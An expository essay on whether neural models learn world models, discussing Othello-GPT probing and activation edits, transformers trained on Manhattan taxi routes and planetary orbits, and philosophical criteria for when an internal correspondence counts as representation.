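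Training can reduce the errors, but perhaps only for the things it covers. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training two small models to count legs on artificial drawings of animals. Their accuracy on altered photographs of animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%. They improved less, and less consistently, on other objects, apparently because they had learned to check legs rather than pictures in general.

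The tools used to make and mark these tests can have the same biases as the models being tested. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that when researchers asked an image generator for animals with the wrong number of legs, only 110 of 302 pictures were usable, compared with 120 of 135 for objects in the wrong colour, though some of the rejected pictures were just unclear. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) tests whether image generators can depict the consequences of an invented law of nature, and it uses other models as judges. In early trials, one judge gave high marks to pictures in which everything looked normal. A person therefore has to check at least some of the pictures and marks.

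### Othello-GPT

A researcher can change what the model has computed from its input instead of changing the input itself. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with the board game Othello, in which a player must place each disc so that it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line, and then flips them. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, and the model never received the rules or a picture of the board.

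Othello-GPT's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games can't explain this, because a model trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of the total, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

A small neural network used as a probe could tell from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer it was wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained copy of the model. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, so the team concluded that the model's representation of the board was not linear. But the linear probes had failed because of the labels the researchers chose. In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a linear probe works well if it looks for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".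 The model predicts both players' moves, so it apparently tracks which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent.

To see whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it:

1. Give the model the first part of a game and read the board with the probe.
2. Choose a square, change its contents (for example, from a white disc to a black one), and work out which moves would be legal on the new board.
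3. Adjust the activation vector x in small steps until the probe reads the new board. Each step replaces x with x − α ∂L/∂x, where L is the probe's error measured against the new board and α is the size of the step.
4. Run the next layer and repeat the adjustment, up to the last layer.
5. If the new board has N legal moves, compare them with the model's N most probable moves.

The fourth step is necessary because the model can undo the edit. In one example, the team changed a disc at one layer and the next layer changed it back, presumably because the list of moves still implied the original board.

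The error is the number of illegal moves among the model's top N plus the number of legal moves missing from them, so each wrong move counts twice. On 1,000 boards that a legal game could reach, the average error with the edit was 0.12, or one wrong move in about 17 boards. Without the edit, it was 2.68 when the model's predictions were scored against the new boards. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average error was 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without.

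In the Othello experiment, the list of moves implied one board and the edited activations implied another, and the model's predictions followed the edited board. This shows that the model uses its representation of the board to make predictions. Decoding alone could not have shown this, because a model may never use the information a probe finds. For example, a probe can find latitudes in Llama-2's activations even if the model never uses them. Some of the edited boards were also unreachable in legal play. Associations between lists of moves and replies can't explain the result on those boards, because no game in the corpus led to one.

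The model can represent the board without playing by the rules as a person would. Three of the original researchers, Li and colleagues, acknowledged in 2025 that later investigations had found "a variety of brittle heuristics" in its predictions. The 2024 blog post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes some of them. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it marks squares in that row as the opponent's. It does not respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board, although the rule is the same everywhere.

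These findings are compatible. The model's moves depend on a representation of the board, and many local rules, each covering a few squares, update that representation. These rules could fail in positions that were rare in training, even if the model is almost always right in ordinary games.

### Taxi routes in New York

A model can also be almost always right about the next step without having a consistent picture of the whole. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and others trained transformers on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. Some models were trained on the shortest routes, others on random walks. The next turn the models predicted was legal nearly 100% of the time.

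The team then tested whether the turns fitted together into a map. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination should allow exactly the same continuations, while routes that lead to different intersections should differ in at least one. Next-turn accuracy barely tests this, because many intersections in a grid of streets allow the same next turn, so a model could confuse two of them for a long time without suggesting an illegal turn. The models did poorly on these tests, especially those trained on the shortest routes.

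The team also reconstructed the map that a model's routes implied, and it contained streets at impossible angles and streets that passed over others. The model had trained on random wanderings, which gave it the best chance to learn the streets. Random errors don't explain the result, because routes from the true map with random errors added still produced a recognisable Manhattan.

When the researchers replaced 1% of the turns with other legal ones, a model trained on the shortest routes reached its destination about two thirds of the time, down from nearly always. At 1% per turn, a 40-turn route has a 33% chance of including at least one such detour, so a single detour was probably often enough to keep the model from reaching its destination.

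One objection is that the training data for these models never showed a driver leaving the shortest route, so the models had no reason to learn how to recover from a detour. The models trained on random walks handled detours much better, which supports the objection. But the objection doesn't explain the impossible streets, which came from one of the models trained on random walks.

Another objection is that the tests look only at routes, not activations. A probe could read the current intersection from the models' activations more than 90% of the time. The activations therefore contained good information about location, even though the models' routes did not add up to a possible map. The routes matter more to somebody who needs directions, but the probe's result also matters for understanding what the models have learned.

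The impossible streets are in neither Manhattan nor the taxi routes in the training data, so they aren't data artefacts in the sense used here. The model produced them by filling the gaps between those routes, so a search of the corpus would not have found them.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa and others used planets for a related test in 2025, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation determines these orbits. The force between two bodies is

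F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model had worked out this law, it should need only a little extra training to predict forces as well.

The team trained the model this way, then searched for a simple formula that matched its predictions. The formulas looked nothing like Newton's law and varied between samples of solar systems. The researchers concluded that the model had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks, not the underlying mechanics.

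A model that predicts the positions of planets without learning Newton's law may still have learned more than accidents of its data. Kepler could predict those positions from the ellipses that planets follow, decades before Newton explained the ellipses with a force. The ellipses are genuine structure too, and a model that predicts only positions has little reason to go further than Kepler did.

The extra training is also an imperfect test of what the model had learned before. A model that learns a new task easily and correctly probably had the right representation already, but one that doesn't may either lack the representation or have it in a form that a little training can't reach. An experiment like the one on Othello would help to distinguish these two possibilities, this time by editing a suspected representation of force or mass inside the model and checking how the predicted orbit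 changes.

The researchers also gave examples of forces to general-purpose language models, which didn't recover the law either. Those models date from mid-2025 and the prompts contained only a few examples, so this result is weak evidence about what current models can do.

In the same study, the researchers also trained models on new tasks about the Othello board. The models tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both, which is all that next-move prediction requires. The earlier experiment with edited boards doesn't contradict this, because that team scored only whether the predicted moves were legal.

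### When a correspondence counts as representation

Whether a model uses what a probe finds also matters to philosophers. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) argues that a structural correspondence can count as representation only if the system exploits it, because structural similarities are everywhere. In Williams's example, distances between points in a frog's brain activity might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy by chance, but nobody would say that the frog represents the asteroids.

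Exploitation has two requirements. The system's processing must depend on the internal structure, so that changing the structure changes what the system does. The system's success at its task must also depend on how well the structure matches what it is supposed to represent. The frog might meet the first requirement but would fail the second, since it would catch flies just as well if the asteroids moved.

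When structure in a language model appears to reflect the world, the main alternative explanation is that it reflects the text. For example, the arrangement of colour words in a model's activations resembles both the arrangement of real colours and the way people use colour words. The model might use only the second resemblance, in which case the first is a side effect.

Williams proposes testing this with cases where the facts and the word counts disagree. Text probably mentions Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. A researcher could adjust the activations to match the true capitals more closely, then to match the word counts more closely, and see which change improves the model's performance more. Chen, Gan and others did half of this in 2023. They pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates, and the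 model became worse at naming the city's country. They did not compare this with pushing the activations away from the word counts, so the model may have been relying on either the coordinates or the counts.

Whether the same activations count as a success or a failure depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A base model that continued to answer "Warsaw" would still be predicting text correctly, and Williams argues that this is the only task its training gave it. If people had also rewarded the model for true answers, "Warsaw" would now be a mistake. But human raters make mistakes too, so post-training rewards answers that the raters believe are true, even when they are wrong.

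Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, considers a more demanding kind of representation, in which the system must respond to what a state is about and not just to its position in a statistical space. The state must also be able to be wrong in a way that matters within the system. Othello-GPT offers at most a hint of this. After an edit, its activations represent a board that the moves did not produce, and a later layer may correct the error. But the correction could simply be the same calculation running again.

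Li and colleagues avoid the question of meaning and define a world model by what a researcher can measure. Let w be a state of the world, α(w) the input it gives rise to, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into activations. The activations contain a world model if there are simple functions g and φ such that

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w),

at least approximately. In Othello, w is the game in progress, α(w) is the list of moves, g is the probe and φ(w) is the board. The function g has to be simple because a complicated one could do all the work itself.

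They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A "learned" world model must not already be present in the input, as a map of cities may be in word counts. An "emergent" one must not be recoverable from the output by a function as simple as g. For example, a model trained to name the sentiment of a review will obviously represent sentiment, so that representation is not emergent. A world model is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it in a predictable way, as the edited boards showed for Othello-GPT.

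Accuracy isn't one of the conditions for having a world model. A table listing the next position for every sequence of moves in noughts and crosses would always be right, but it would be odd to say it has a model of the game. Vafa and others instead judge a model by whether its outputs are consistent with a single possible world. The table passes that test, and a taxi model that always tracks its position correctly but outputs streets that don't exist fails it. The definition by Li and colleagues could give the opposite result in both cases.

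### Knowing the answer in advance

All these tests need a source of facts other than the corpus. People judged the colours of objects and counted the dogs' legs, and the researchers had the rules of Othello, a street map of Manhattan and Newton's law. If the source also relies on what people report, the test may only compare one record with another. For example, people asked about the colour of a sheep might answer from picture books.

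A correct answer can also come from the corpus. A model that names Canberra as the capital of Australia hasn't followed the more frequent pairing of Australia with Sydney, but it may have learned the answer from the many pages that state it. The test shows only that the model doesn't rely on one particular statistic, so the researcher has to specify that statistic in advance. Invented cases, such as unreachable board positions, are better tests in this respect because no page can contain the answer.

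The method is least useful for the question people most want answered, which is whether language models feel anything. No independent measure exists of what, if anything, a model feels, so nobody can construct a case in which its text suggests pain but it is known not to be in pain.
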